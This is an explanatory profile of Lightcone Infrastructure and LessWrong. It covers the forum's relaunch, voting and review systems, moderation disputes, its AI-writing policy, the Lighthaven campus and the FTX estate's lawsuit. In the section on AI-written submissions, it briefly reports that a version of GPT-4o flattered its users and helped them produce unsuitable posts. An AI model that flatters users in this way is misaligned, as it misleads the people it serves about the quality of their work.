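# Oliver Habryka and Lightcone Infrastructure, the Team Behind LessWrong and Lighthaven

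## Who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, and how did it grow out of LessWrong?

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs websites, software and a conference venue for people who work on the long-term future of humanity, especially the risks of advanced AI. Its chief executive, Oliver Habryka, started it in 2017 as the team that rebuilt LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and AI. It also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend, and Lighthaven, an event campus of about 30,000 square feet. In January 2026, Habryka said Lightcone had seven core staff.

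This small team matters to AI safety because so much of the field uses its websites and buildings. Eli Rose was a grantmaker who evaluated Lightcone at Open Philanthropy, a large adviser on charitable grants renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. In 2024 he called LessWrong and the Alignment Forum the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of AI safety research agendas. Habryka's decisions about moderation or money therefore affect many people who have never worked for him.

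Most of those people belong to one or both of two overlapping movements. The rationalist community is the network of people, blogs and meetups that grew up around LessWrong and its focus on thinking more accurately. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many members of both worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and many of them think AI is the most likely cause.

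### The old site and its decline

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded LessWrong in 2009 on a modified copy of Reddit's code. Its core was a long series of his essays, the Sequences, which regular users expected newcomers to have read. Readers voted on posts and comments, and the votes added up to a score called karma.

LessWrong declined after about 2012. Yudkowsky had largely stopped writing there, and other strong writers had left for their own blogs, Tumblr or Facebook. One of them, Scott Alexander of the blog Slate Star Codex, later gave several reasons for the decline. Yudkowsky was good at making decision theory, self-help and metaphysics feel like parts of one subject, and without him they seemed like unrelated hobbies. The subjects also attracted cranks. There was a norm against politics, but nobody enforced it well, and one user exploited the voting system to harass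 his opponents. People were unsure which posts deserved the prestigious "Main" section, so they put nearly everything in the one for casual posts. Eventually the site's reputation kept good writers away, which left it to newcomers and made its reputation worse.

In late 2016 Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit known for its workshops on reasoning, argued for reviving or replacing LessWrong. She thought humanity's chances of surviving the century depended partly on whether this community could think together and build on settled arguments. For that it needed one place where a writer could assume that others had read the same key posts and where someone would answer a good objection, and it no longer had one. A user who replied to her could not tell who owned LessWrong and asked whether the three logos on its banner included the owners'.

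Habryka came to think that this last point explained most of the rest. Any online forum decays unless somebody has the authority, money and motivation to keep fixing it, and for years nobody at LessWrong had all three. He included himself in the criticism because he had put off the work for months, hoping that Arbital, another platform for explaining ideas, would solve the problem, but Arbital's plans did not work out.

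### The relaunch

*Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017) introduced the new team. Habryka and Ben Pace worked on the project full-time. Matthew Graves, who posts as Vaniver, provided part-time support and oversight from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Graves also had the final say over the site as its "benevolent dictator for life," a half-joking title used by programmers. Raymond Arnold did part-time web development. The total budget was about $90,000, with $80,000 from a Centre for Effective Altruism grant and $10,000 from a supporter, Eric Rogstad.

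The project legally belonged to CFAR under a common arrangement called fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives and holds money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. This makes donations to the project tax-deductible, and the charity handles the project's accounting.

The founders promised a modern codebase, effective moderation and a culture that absorbed what the rationalist community had learned since 2009. By Habryka's account, a feature he could now write in an afternoon had required three weeks of getting permissions and a newly hired contractor with the old code. But the founders did not see good online discussion as mainly a technical problem, and the strategy Habryka published in September 2017 was largely about culture.

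Habryka mainly wanted the new LessWrong to help the community build on its earlier work. He compared the community to a physics profession with no journals and a single ten-year-old textbook. People had good discussions on Facebook and forgot them within a week. He wanted a shared canon that strong new posts could enter and strong criticism could change, so the new site let any user assemble posts into a sequence that others could vote on. He also wanted sharper filtering, so new posts would appear first on the author's own page, and moderators or users with high karma would promote the better ones. Finally, he planned better moderation tools and a large group of trusted users who could, for example, suspend a heated thread for a while.

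Alexander doubted that any revival would work, because he thought the existing attempts dealt with the site's bad reputation and ignored what had caused it. Habryka replied that naive writing is normal wherever people are learning. Undergraduates have bad ideas too, and they improve when somebody explains why the ideas are bad. The site therefore had to let people write weak posts without making everyone read them. He had interviewed many of the top commenters, and they had typically taken three to six months to start commenting often and six to eight months to start posting often.

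A reader from the effective altruism movement pointed out a gap in those interviews by asking whether Habryka had talked to anyone outside the community whom he would like to attract, such as psychologists, national security staff or synthetic biologists. The reader worried that in-jokes and fan fiction would make the site look like a strange subculture. Habryka replied that forums fail more often by being boring than by being weird, and that some of LessWrong's oddities were deliberate experiments in how to argue well. He may be right about forums in general, but he didn't answer the question about who was missing from the interviews, and a designer who asks only successful users what they needed will learn little about why others left.

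The open beta began that September. The team planned to let users with at least 1,000 karma vote on whether the new site should take over the old address, and expected to archive LessWrong if they voted no. The users voted in March 2018, and the new version moved to lesswrong.com.

In 2018 the team launched the AI Alignment Forum, which it built alongside the new LessWrong, as Pablo notes in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Lightcone Infrastructure*. The Effective Altruism Forum also moved to the same code, with help from Habryka's team.

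### From a website to a campus

By 2021 the name "LessWrong team" no longer fitted. In *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!*, Habryka (2021) listed his team's work beyond the website. They had built grant-making software for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme financed mainly by Tallinn. The software had helped distribute more than $30 million. The team had also supported hundreds of meetups, run a five-day retreat for 60 to 70 people working to reduce extinction risks, and opened a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. Habryka realised the team needed a new name when he used "LessWrong" three times in one sentence at a meeting, to mean the organisation, the web team and the site.

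The new name, announced on September 30, 2021, comes from physics, where an event's future light cone is everything a signal from it could ever reach. Habryka meant it to convey how much a good future could contain. The change in the team's remit mattered more. He had concluded that in-person infrastructure had replaced the website as the main thing holding the community back. Ruby Bloom took charge of LessWrong while Habryka moved mostly into management.

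The announcement invited anyone who wanted to help build a campus for 1,000 people to get in touch. In the discussion below it, a team member described success as a hub of about 500 people in the Bay Area within five to ten years, with smaller hubs in other cities. In March 2023, Lightcone announced that it would close the shared Lightcone Offices, for reasons related to Habryka's wider views on the field. FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there, according to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). The team turned instead to a former inn in Berkeley, which it opened for bookings as Lighthaven on September 30, 2023, according to the announcements collected in LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021). Outside groups mainly rent Lighthaven for conferences and for programmes of up to several months, a narrower use than the permanent home for hundreds of researchers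 that the team had imagined two years before.

Lightcone's legal status changed more slowly than its work, and it was still a sponsored project in mid-2023. It has since become an independent charity, and the donation site Every.org lists it as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, the American tax category for charities. By the end of 2025 it was a fiscal sponsor itself, and that year it received about $1 million on behalf of a few projects it favoured. It charged them nothing, while other sponsors usually keep 6% to 12%.

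Lightcone most recently returned to grant-making with Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors can rely on shared evaluators and split the cost of a grant without committing money in advance. It had completed its first round of grants by November 2026. On December 1, Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read blogger on AI, made it a focus of his annual advice to donors in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In 2025 he sat on CFAR's board and said he had a conflict of interest regarding Lightcone.

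### Who does what

Roles at Lightcone change often. Habryka has led the organisation throughout and directly manages almost everyone on the core team. In 2025, Mowshowitz named him and Rafe Kennedy as its two leaders. Pace worked on moderation norms in 2017, and in November 2025 he directed Inkhaven, a month-long residency at Lighthaven whose participants publish a blog post every day. Arnold moved from part-time programming to a mixture of jobs, and in October 2023 he advertised for someone to run events at the new campus. Bloom was appointed to lead the website in 2021.

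In January 2026, Habryka described the core staff as generalists who move between design, programming, construction, legal work, fundraising and running conferences. He reshuffles teams and their leaders every few weeks, and nearly every member has managed every other member on some project. Staff usually work in pairs, spending many hours talking through one assigned priority. *How my team at Lightcone sometimes gets stuff done* (2022), written by a team member, describes working in pairs as a default way for the campus staff to concentrate despite constant interruptions, and notes that the website staff interrupted one another less.

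### Staying small on purpose

A long-serving employee made the case for growing slowly in *Don't grow your org fast* (2025). Four people who spend their days together can share a detailed picture of what they are doing. With seven or eight, meetings of the whole team still work, though badly. By ten or twelve they stop working, and the team needs managers. Middle managers don't see the finished work or the accounts first-hand, so they start to rely on proxies. A bad hire also does more harm than a good hire does good. The writer blames something like a site outage on a decision that a trial candidate made and a fairly new colleague approved.

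The essay's main example is the team's move from software to buildings. When Habryka decided that in-person work mattered more, he had a team of five or six. Everyone switched except the essay's author, who volunteered to stay with the website. An organisation with 20 or 40 engineers could hardly have asked them to start designing rooms and managing contractors. It would probably have kept writing software, whether or not that was still the best use of its money. The argument is persuasive about flexibility, but it rests on one case described by a member of the team. The author also concedes that the approach leaves Habryka less time for other things and may make him the bottleneck.

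Habryka's principles began as short memos he wrote to his staff every Sunday. He started publishing them in November 2025, under titles such as "Close open loops" and "Do not hand off what you cannot pick up". The first, *Question the Requirements* (2025), borrows Elon Musk's rule that every requirement should carry the name of the person who made it, and that others should challenge it however clever that person is. Habryka turns this rule into a method for delegating. The person assigning a task sketches a concrete solution, then explains the larger problem behind it. The person receiving the task discards the sketch and starts again from the problem.

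He gives an example from the campus. Check-in had been a nuisance at three events running, so he used his weekly memo to ask a colleague, Ronny, to build a simpler system. Ronny answered that they should not have a check-in system at all. Individual room bookings had brought in only about $3,000 over the last few events and had used up rooms that could have held sessions. Ronny argued that better booking software would not be worth the effort if Lightcone offered 60% fewer rooms for booking.

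A later memo on automation starts from the same question and adds that a small staff benefits unusually much from every task it can automate. For example, Lightcone found no realistic way to automate QuickBooks, the standard accounting program, so it rebuilt much of its own system from scratch. The projects it sponsors now use parts of that system too.

One reader of the first memo, a software engineer, objected that some requirements come from experts who cannot quickly explain them, and that a team that insists on understanding everything will throw away useful information. The engineer thought this was already happening at LessWrong, where the staff seemed slow to act on complaints that users did not phrase in the team's own terms, but suspected that old code was a bigger cause of the delay.

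In January 2026, Lightcone opened its first active hiring round in almost two years, for a designer, a campus manager and one more generalist. Candidates normally work a trial of one or two weeks and then a longer one of up to three months. Habryka warns them that many staff routinely work 60 hours a week, and he looks for people who have committed their careers to reducing existential risk from AI. Lightcone aims to pay about 70% of what a person could earn in industry, with a cap of $300,000 to $400,000.

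That salary discount has been contentious since 2021, when a commenter pointed out that people give up more pay the more they share the organisation's goals, which rewards them for hiding their commitment. A defender compared the job to planting a hedge between your own garden and a neighbour's, where a landscaper who also wants the hedge can fairly charge the neighbour less than the full rate. Other nonprofits often pay less than Lightcone, so its salaries may still attract people from that sector. An experienced engineer does give up pay, though, and the loss compounds over a career.

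## How do LessWrong and the Alignment Forum work, and what influence have they had?

Moderators review a newcomer's first post on LessWrong before other readers can see it. If they find it a poor fit, it goes onto a public list of rejected submissions. Posts by established users appear immediately. According to LessWrong's FAQ, moderators also sort posts into two classes. Frontpage posts should appeal broadly to the site's readers, stay relevant for years and try to explain more than persuade. Personal blogposts can be about anything, including politics and community disputes, but they appear in the main list of new posts only if a reader ticks a box.

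That list uses a formula borrowed from the programmers' site Hacker News that moves posts up as they get votes and down as they age. Moderators also pick about three Frontpage posts a week as Curated and email them to subscribers. The mailing list had more than 30,000 people in January 2025, and typically over half of them opened the email.

In 2025, Lightcone added a personalized feed of new and archived writing to the front page. Even Habryka, who reads LessWrong for about two hours a day, had found that the old list of recent comments no longer showed him what he wanted. He isn't satisfied with the feed either, because it shows him too many old posts and the team hasn't worked out how to display long, branching threads.

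### Votes and the annual review

A post's karma depends on who votes as well as on how many people do. Readers click once for an ordinary vote or hold the button for a strong one. These are some of the weights that LessWrong's *vote strength* page gave in November 2025:

| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
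| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

If five newcomers each give a post an ordinary upvote and one regular with 10,000 karma gives it a strong downvote, the post's score falls by 4 points, because the newcomers add 5 and the regular removes 9. Weighting votes this way is meant to give more say to people whose writing the community already values. One user recalled that the team also wanted to stop a rush of new accounts from swamping the site's culture. Votes are anonymous, and even the staff look at who cast them only when they suspect serious abuse, such as one person voting from several accounts.

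Karma mostly reflects how readers felt about a post when it was new, so since 2019 the site has also held an annual review of older posts. In *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), one of the team members sceptical of the review defended it, arguing that most of LessWrong's subjects don't allow quick, decisive experiments, so the community needs some other way to notice that an idea it was excited about was wrong.

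According to LessWrong, the review usually takes two weeks of nominations, four weeks of written reviews and two weeks of final voting. Each voter has 500 points, and a vote of strength *n* uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 of them. A vote of strength 1 therefore uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, so a voter can cast up to eleven votes of strength 9. The team then multiplies each vote by the voter's strong-vote power, so people whose votes carry more weight in everyday voting also have more weight in the review.

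Users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024, and voters nominated 671 of them. *Voting results for the 2024 review* reports that only 196 received both a written review and a positive vote total, and that the top 50 went into the site's "Best of" collection. The review had 363 voters and 94 reviewers.

One user objected that a contest for the best posts is badly designed for finding bad ones, and proposed a second review for posts that were popular but wrong. A defender answered that anyone can find those by comparing posts' original karma with their review results, and that a critical review with at least 10 karma appears beside the winning post. Another user had noticed that the rules create a perverse incentive, because a post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first one helps the post qualify.

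### The Alignment Forum

The AI Alignment Forum shares LessWrong's database and user accounts, but far fewer people can post there directly. The forum's FAQ *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, written in 2021 and still online in November 2026, put membership at about 50 to 100. The forum usually offers membership only when several existing members are excited about a person's work, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify. An independent board, which includes representatives of the main research organisations, oversees major decisions.

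Anything an Alignment Forum member publishes there also appears on LessWrong, where any user can discuss it. Members can also promote a LessWrong post or comment to the Alignment Forum, and its author can then join the discussion there. Non-members can submit work directly to the Alignment Forum. The AI Alignment Forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members* says they will get a decision within three days and at least a one-sentence explanation of any rejection. The submission is live on LessWrong in the meantime. Each site has its own karma, though LessWrong's main score combines the two.

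A user complained in *the alignment forum should have more transparent membership* that outsiders can't see how people become members, and that the process probably misses some who deserve it. Someone involved in setting up the forum replied that nearly all the researchers they consulted had refused to take part in an open one, because the quality of open forums is so low. That is a good reason to have a bar for membership, but the user had already accepted the need for one and was asking for the process to be public, which the reply didn't address.

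### AI-written submissions

New content on LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, by Habryka's account, and much of it broke the site's rules on AI text. Chatbots caused this by recommending LessWrong to people who wanted to discuss AI and then helping them write. Rejections jumped in March 2025, which Habryka attributes to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users. Lightcone improved its automatic detection of AI text and gave its moderators a new interface, modelled on a fast email program, which Habryka estimates cut processing time by about 40%.

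LessWrong adopted its first full policy on AI writing that same month. First-time writers could not submit any AI text. Established users could submit it if they added significant value, vouched for everything in it, spent at least one minute per 50 words, and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant.

The policy included an unusual exception, still in force, for AI agents. An agent may post without a human collaborator if it has information that is not widely known and good reason to think that publishing it would make a good future for humanity substantially more likely. This applies even if somebody would prefer to keep the information secret.

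In March 2026, LessWrong replaced the rules for human authors and admitted it had enforced the old ones "very inconsistently" on established users. Text that a language model wrote or substantially edited must now go in a labelled block that names the model. Light editing, code and help with research are exempt. The site's detector now automatically rejects suspect posts by established users as well as newcomers, and at a lower threshold, but it ignores text inside the labelled blocks.

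The team argues that readers treat prose as testimony. If an essay says that its author found a result surprising, readers learn something about the author's mind, unless a model invented the surprise. Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, objected that the policy lumped very different kinds of help together. He dictates his drafts, has Google's Gemini tidy them in his own style, and edits the result. As he read the rules, he would have had to label several of his most popular posts as AI output, and he expected readers to skip anything with that label. He proposed that authors instead declare that they stand by a text as if they had written it.

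Habryka rejected this because he had seen too many people misjudge their own AI-assisted writing, including users with high karma. But he and a colleague told Nanda that his posts were fine, since dictation with light editing is allowed and the detector had given them a score of zero. In practice, a lot depends on whether the detector flags a text or a moderator thinks it seems machine-written. Nanda could not have known from the published policy that his posts would be accepted.

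One moderator partly disagreed with the new design because they worried more than Habryka about AI text damaging the site's culture. They wanted the blocks of AI text to look like quotations, so that someone skimming a post would not mistake them for the author's own words. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, chose a looser policy. It requires authors to disclose AI use and makes poor posts less visible, but mostly lets readers decide what is worth their time.

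### The ban of Said Achmiz

Authors on LessWrong do some of the moderating themselves. A user with 50 karma can delete comments on their own Personal posts and ban people from commenting there. At 2,000 karma, these powers extend to their Frontpage posts. One such ban led to the site's most disputed moderation decision of recent years.

Said Achmiz had commented on LessWrong since its early days and was known for demanding definitions and examples. He also built GreaterWrong, an alternative way to read the site, and a website for Yudkowsky's Sequences. Moderators had been warning him about his manner for about eight years. In 2023, after a long quarrel between Achmiz and another prominent user, Duncan Sabien, the moderators limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. In the summer of 2025, an author banned Achmiz from commenting on his posts, and Achmiz and others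 called the author a coward. The following month, Habryka (2025) banned Achmiz from the whole site for three years in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*.

Habryka's main reason was an imbalance of effort. He guesses that answering a critical comment takes an author about five times as long as writing it takes the critic. The critic can leave at any point, while the author feels watched. Habryka also argued that Achmiz's questions could pass for curiosity but carried an accusation, and that Achmiz denied making it when challenged. Achmiz held that authors always owe an answer to a simple request for clarification, and that readers should take silence as a sign of the author's ignorance. The moderators had told him that this was not the site's norm, but most authors never saw them say so.

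Habryka also suspected that the votes misled authors. He thought that three replies into an argument, almost everybody had stopped voting except the moderators and a few very active users, whose votes carry a lot of weight. An author whose replies were downvoted might then conclude that the whole site disagreed with them. He said he had not examined the votes and wasn't confident of this explanation.

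Habryka had considered appointing independent judges, but decided they would be expensive to recruit and have less at stake than he did. He preferred to decide alone, take responsibility for the decision and encourage colleagues who disagreed to say so publicly. Achmiz had two weeks to defend himself under the announcement. There is no formal appeal, though Habryka noted that unhappy users could leave, or try to persuade Yudkowsky or Lightcone's board to replace him.

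Achmiz replied that he hadn't failed to learn anything and simply disagreed with the moderators about how to run a forum. In May 2026, a friend of his who has written more than 100 LessWrong posts published the longest objection, *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*. It accuses Habryka of treating criticism as punishment and of rarely asking whether Achmiz's criticisms were correct. In one thread, an author claimed that his explanation of yeast would enable a reader to make hard cider. Achmiz cited instructions according to which naive methods give poor results. Habryka used the exchange as an example of insinuation without discussing whether Achmiz was right about the cider.

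The essay also points out a contradiction in Habryka's position. He justified his nearly unchecked authority partly by saying that people can go elsewhere, but the 2017 relaunch was meant to bring a scattered community back to one place. The more the site succeeds at this, the more a user loses by being banned.

The two sides also disagree about whether author-level bans would have been enough. In a 2026 exchange, *alleged local norms of telling the truth even on awkward social matters*, a defender of the site-wide ban guessed that an author-level ban would have been enough for one particular author, but argued that others might still feel obliged to answer whole posts that Achmiz wrote about their work. Habryka answered that the team had tried author-level bans and that Achmiz had attacked the authors who used them.

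Nobody has measured how many writers Achmiz drove away. One author, who posts as Benquo, had heard that the moderators were naming Achmiz as a major reason Benquo left. Benquo denied this in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?*, although he also found Achmiz rude and his demands for rigour badly prioritised. Habryka's account of how these threads wear authors down is plausible, but his case for banning Achmiz from the whole site depends on a loss of writers, and his evidence for that loss is mainly private conversations and his own experience.

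### The charge of groupthink

Critics have long worried that weighted votes let insiders reward people who think like them. Much of this argument has taken place on the EA Forum, which copied LessWrong's system. *Revisiting the karma system* says its author had written fewer than a dozen full posts there and already had a strong vote worth 5 points, several times a beginner's. A small group with such votes can decide which threads others see. A commenter on *eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* was astonished that insiders could have up to 16 times an outsider's voting power. Reaching that multiple on LessWrong takes 500,000 karma, but a regular with 1,000 already has a strong vote worth six times a newcomer's.

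Toby Tremlett, who works on the EA Forum, defended the weights in a 2025 discussion, *Poll*. He finds that karma tracks good judgement fairly well, usually agrees when a post is voted below zero, and rarely sees people use strong downvotes to bury good work. This is weak evidence against groupthink, because someone who shares the group's tastes would have the same impression. Habryka's description of voting deep in threads supports the critics, at least for long arguments. LessWrong says it publishes separate annual review results for users with at least 1,000 karma and for all voters, so outsiders can check how far the two sets of results differ.

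Authors' power to ban their critics raises a similar worry. Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team replied in 2023 that the site has to be enjoyable for its writers, and that a banned critic can still publish a separate post. He was less comfortable when an author proposed new norms for everyone and blocked the people likely to object, and he suggested that such posts be open to all commenters.

### Evidence of influence

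The best evidence that LessWrong has affected AI safety comes from two surveys by Open Philanthropy, then one of Lightcone's funders. It invited people it thought were doing promising work on AI safety and other global catastrophic risks, and asked what had helped them enter the field or do better work. About 200 people answered in 2020. Open Philanthropy weighted their answers by how much impact it expected each person to have, then compared the totals with each organisation's costs.

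LessWrong cost $46 per weighted impact point, compared with $9 for SPARC (a summer programme for mathematically talented teenagers), $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and the EA Forum together. SPARC relied mostly on volunteers, and the calculation left out the value of their time.

About 350 people answered the 2023 survey, which asked them to choose their four most important influences. In counts rounded to the nearest five, 80,000 Hours received 125 mentions, LessWrong 40 (excluding Yudkowsky's writing, which received 45) and Lightcone's other work 15. Habryka divided these counts by rough budgets and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. He called this an abuse of the numbers, and the difference means very little because the counts are so rounded.

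Eli Rose, the grantmaker who had evaluated Lightcone, thought the surveys were good evidence that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had shaped many careers. But he doubted that they captured harm, since people whom the site had put off or led into worse work were unlikely to be invited. The surveys also can't show whether the same discussions would have happened on another platform.

Rose's other caution, which matters most to donors, is that the figures describe the average value of past spending rather than the value of an additional dollar. Users write most of LessWrong's content for free, so extra money may add little. Rose guessed that returns diminish 3 to 10 times more steeply for LessWrong than for many other grantees, but called the figure "very made-up".

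LessWrong had 4.2 million users and 22 million page views in 2025, according to Google Analytics. It had nearly twice as many users and about 65% more page views than in earlier years. Some of the growth came from chatbots sending people to the site, and visits alone aren't evidence that LessWrong changed what anyone thought or did.

Lightcone relies on testimony to show the sites' influence. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said in 2020 that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10. In a funding application, Lightcone quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, saying that a LessWrong post was a major factor in his choice of research. It also quotes Matt Clifford, who helped to prepare Britain's 2023 AI summit. He was struck that officials and researchers in China sorted AI risks much as a LessWrong post would, but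 said he didn't know how much of the resemblance was causal. Lightcone chose these examples, but Hubinger's at least comes from the person influenced and names the post.

LessWrong's software is losing its most important outside user, the EA Forum. In June 2026, *EA Forum Update* (Etherington, 2026) announced that the forum was moving to a new codebase because the old one was expensive to host and hard to maintain with less than one full-time engineer. Lightcone had faced similar problems with its own version and spent about eight staff-months rebuilding much of it in 2025. Habryka says the site is now faster than ever, but some of his staff disagreed with the choice.

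### Websites for other groups

Lightcone reached its largest audience in 2025 through the website it designed for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote the scenario with help from Scott Alexander. The site opened in April 2025 and had about 5 million users and 10 million page views that year. Habryka says the US vice president read the scenario. He claims about 30% of the credit for its impact and gives the writers the rest.

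He claims far less, about 7%, for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book from MIRI that became a *New York Times* bestseller. Lightcone built the website and worked on marketing, but failed to talk the publisher out of a cover Habryka hated.

*Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party could win back voters, was an odder job for an organisation concerned with AI. Lightcone built the report's website in a week, with about three all-nighters. Habryka thinks American governance will affect how the world handles AI, and that the report's advice would improve that governance. The report's team said they hired Lightcone only because it could build an excellent site quickly, and that they were not endorsing its other work or views. Habryka believes the site increased the report's impact by 60% to 70% and puts Lightcone's share of the credit at about 35%, though an increase of that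 size would imply a share nearer 40%.

These shares are hard to test because each project launched only once. Nobody knows how far *AI 2027* would have spread on a plainer site. Habryka says several other groups later asked Lightcone for something similar, which shows that they admired the design but doesn't show how many readers it attracted. There is also no single correct way to divide the credit. If the scenario needed both its text and its design to succeed, each team could claim nearly all of it.

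The value of the attention is also hard to estimate. Habryka calculates that buying 10 million page views through online advertising would have cost about $20 million, while running ads on the site would have earned about $20,000. The project cost the two teams roughly $750,000, so it looks like a bargain by the first comparison and a large loss by the second. Neither comparison shows whether the attention did any good. Habryka guesses that it did, even though he disagrees with the scenario's timelines, but he says this is "certainly not obvious".

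## How is Lighthaven paid for, and what happened with the FTX money?

Lighthaven is Lightcone's most expensive project and the only one that earns much money. The team bought the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel in Berkeley, for $16.5 million in November 2022 and spent about $6 million renovating it. According to Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, Lighthaven hosted more than 35 programmes and large events in a year. Lightcone helps clients with some of the operations.

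Habryka designed Lighthaven for conversations among two to six people. At most conferences people talk standing up in hallways, where a group can easily grow to 20. Lighthaven has many nooks, indoors and out, that comfortably hold about eight, so bigger groups tend to split. Attendees rated the venue 9.4 out of 10 on average at conferences where the organisers asked. Habryka also hoped that some weekend visitors would return for longer programmes and eventually settle there as researchers. By late 2024 six people had that kind of lasting support.

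Lightcone runs two events of its own. One is LessOnline, an annual conference for bloggers and their readers. In 2024 it broke even only if you ignore staff time. In 2025 it drew over 600 people and made between $50,000 and $100,000, with about half as much work from the core team as the year before.

The other is Inkhaven, the daily writing residency. Its 41 writers produced 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong in November 2025, and their posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 28 for everyone else's. The residents' average may be slightly inflated, since people who spend a month together probably read and vote for each other's work. One reader who had found the front page increasingly "corporate" thought the range of subjects improved a lot. Residents paid $2,000 to $4,000 each, though around half needed financial help, and sponsors added about $75,000. Habryka estimates that Inkhaven still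 cost Lightcone about $50,000, mostly in rent it could have earned from other clients that month.

### Pricing for allied groups

In 2024, Lightcone negotiated many of its prices with groups it already knew. The client estimated the most it would pay before preferring its next-best venue, Lightcone estimated its marginal cost (the extra money it would spend because of the event), and they settled on the midpoint. For example, if an event would cost Lightcone $10,000 and the client would pay up to $20,000, the price would be $15,000, and each side would be $5,000 better off than if the event had gone elsewhere.

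The rule assumes that both sides report their numbers honestly. A client that understates its maximum as $16,000 pays only $13,000, and Lightcone can't easily check the figure. That may be tolerable among groups that trust each other and expect to do business again. Marginal cost also leaves out the mortgage and other fixed costs, so Lightcone could gain on every booking and still lose money over the year.

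Habryka uses the same numbers to estimate what the campus is worth. Clients' maximum prices averaged about twice the marginal cost, as in the example above, so the value to the client was about 1.33 times what it paid. Multiplying the roughly $3.1 million in event revenue he projected for 2025 by that ratio gives $4.1 million, more than the campus cost to run. He concludes that anyone who thinks the host organisations deserve funding should think Lighthaven does too. But his estimate assumes that the ratio for clients who negotiated this way also holds for all the others, and a charity's willingness to pay for a venue is only a rough guide to the good its event will do.

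A commenter on the 2024 fundraiser thought the rule was too generous for a landlord close to bankruptcy. The commenter argued that regular clients would lose their whole share of the gain if Lighthaven closed, so they should accept a price near the most they would be willing to pay.

### Buying the hotel

Money was much easier to raise when Lightcone planned the campus. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, was giving away large sums through the FTX Foundation, and Habryka says its grantmakers encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. According to the complaint that FTX's managers later filed, the foundation discussed the purchase throughout 2022 with CFAR, Lightcone's legal home at the time. In July and August, the foundation sent two payments of $500,000 to a title company, which holds a buyer's deposit until a property sale closes.

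Jaan Tallinn financed the purchase through Slimrock Investments, a company he owns in Singapore. Slimrock lent $20 million, with $16.5 million for the hotel and $3.5 million for repairs and renovation. The loan is secured on the property, so Slimrock can take the campus if Lightcone fails to repay. Lightcone pays 5% interest, or $1 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Open Philanthropy provided most of another $3 million or so for the building work. Water damage and mould were worse than Habryka had expected, which raised the cost of the work.

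The sale closed on about November 4, 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, and it soon became clear that there had been extensive fraud at the company.

Habryka has since guessed that Lighthaven would have been a sensible purchase even without FTX, but that nobody would have taken the risk of funding it. It replaced shared offices that cost around $1 million a year. He estimated that by late 2024 the campus had left Lightcone about $2.5 million worse off than keeping those offices would have, assuming the property was worth the $20 million owed on it. He thought a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel might pay only $15 million, which would make the loss $7.5 million.

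### The estate's claim

Habryka says Lightcone received about $4 million in FTX grants, all in 2022, and had spent nearly all of it when FTX collapsed. It spent most of the money on the shared offices, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The FTX estate (the managers of the bankrupt exchange) wanted the money back for FTX's creditors.

American bankruptcy law lets an estate recover certain payments that a company made in the two years before it failed, including payments made to defraud its creditors, even if the recipient didn't know about the fraud. A supplier who sold FTX something in good faith can generally keep payment up to the value of the goods. A charity usually gives its donor nothing comparable in return, so it may have to return the money even if it has already spent it as the donor asked.

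The estate sued in the Delaware bankruptcy court on May 13, 2024. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists four defendants: CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., the company that held the hotel, and the FTX Foundation. Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. was an odd target because Habryka had incorporated it for future projects, and it had so far done little more than open a bank account, which contained $50.

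The estate sought $4.9 million, according to Longterm Wiki's account of the court filings. This consisted of a $2 million grant in March 2022 and 14 later transfers worth $2.9 million. If the total included the $1 million deposit, the grants came to about $3.9 million, which fits Habryka's figure. So the two sides seem to have agreed on roughly how much FTX had paid but disagreed about what Lightcone owed.

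The estate had a strong argument from fairness as well as from the statute, because FTX's customers had got nothing for the money and other charities were paying it back. According to the *FTX examiner report*, the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them. Habryka noted in *Habryka's Quick takes* that Effective Ventures US, then the legal home of several effective altruism projects, moved to settle for all $22.5 million it had received in 2022. CFAR and Lightcone had also not answered several of the estate's messages in 2023.

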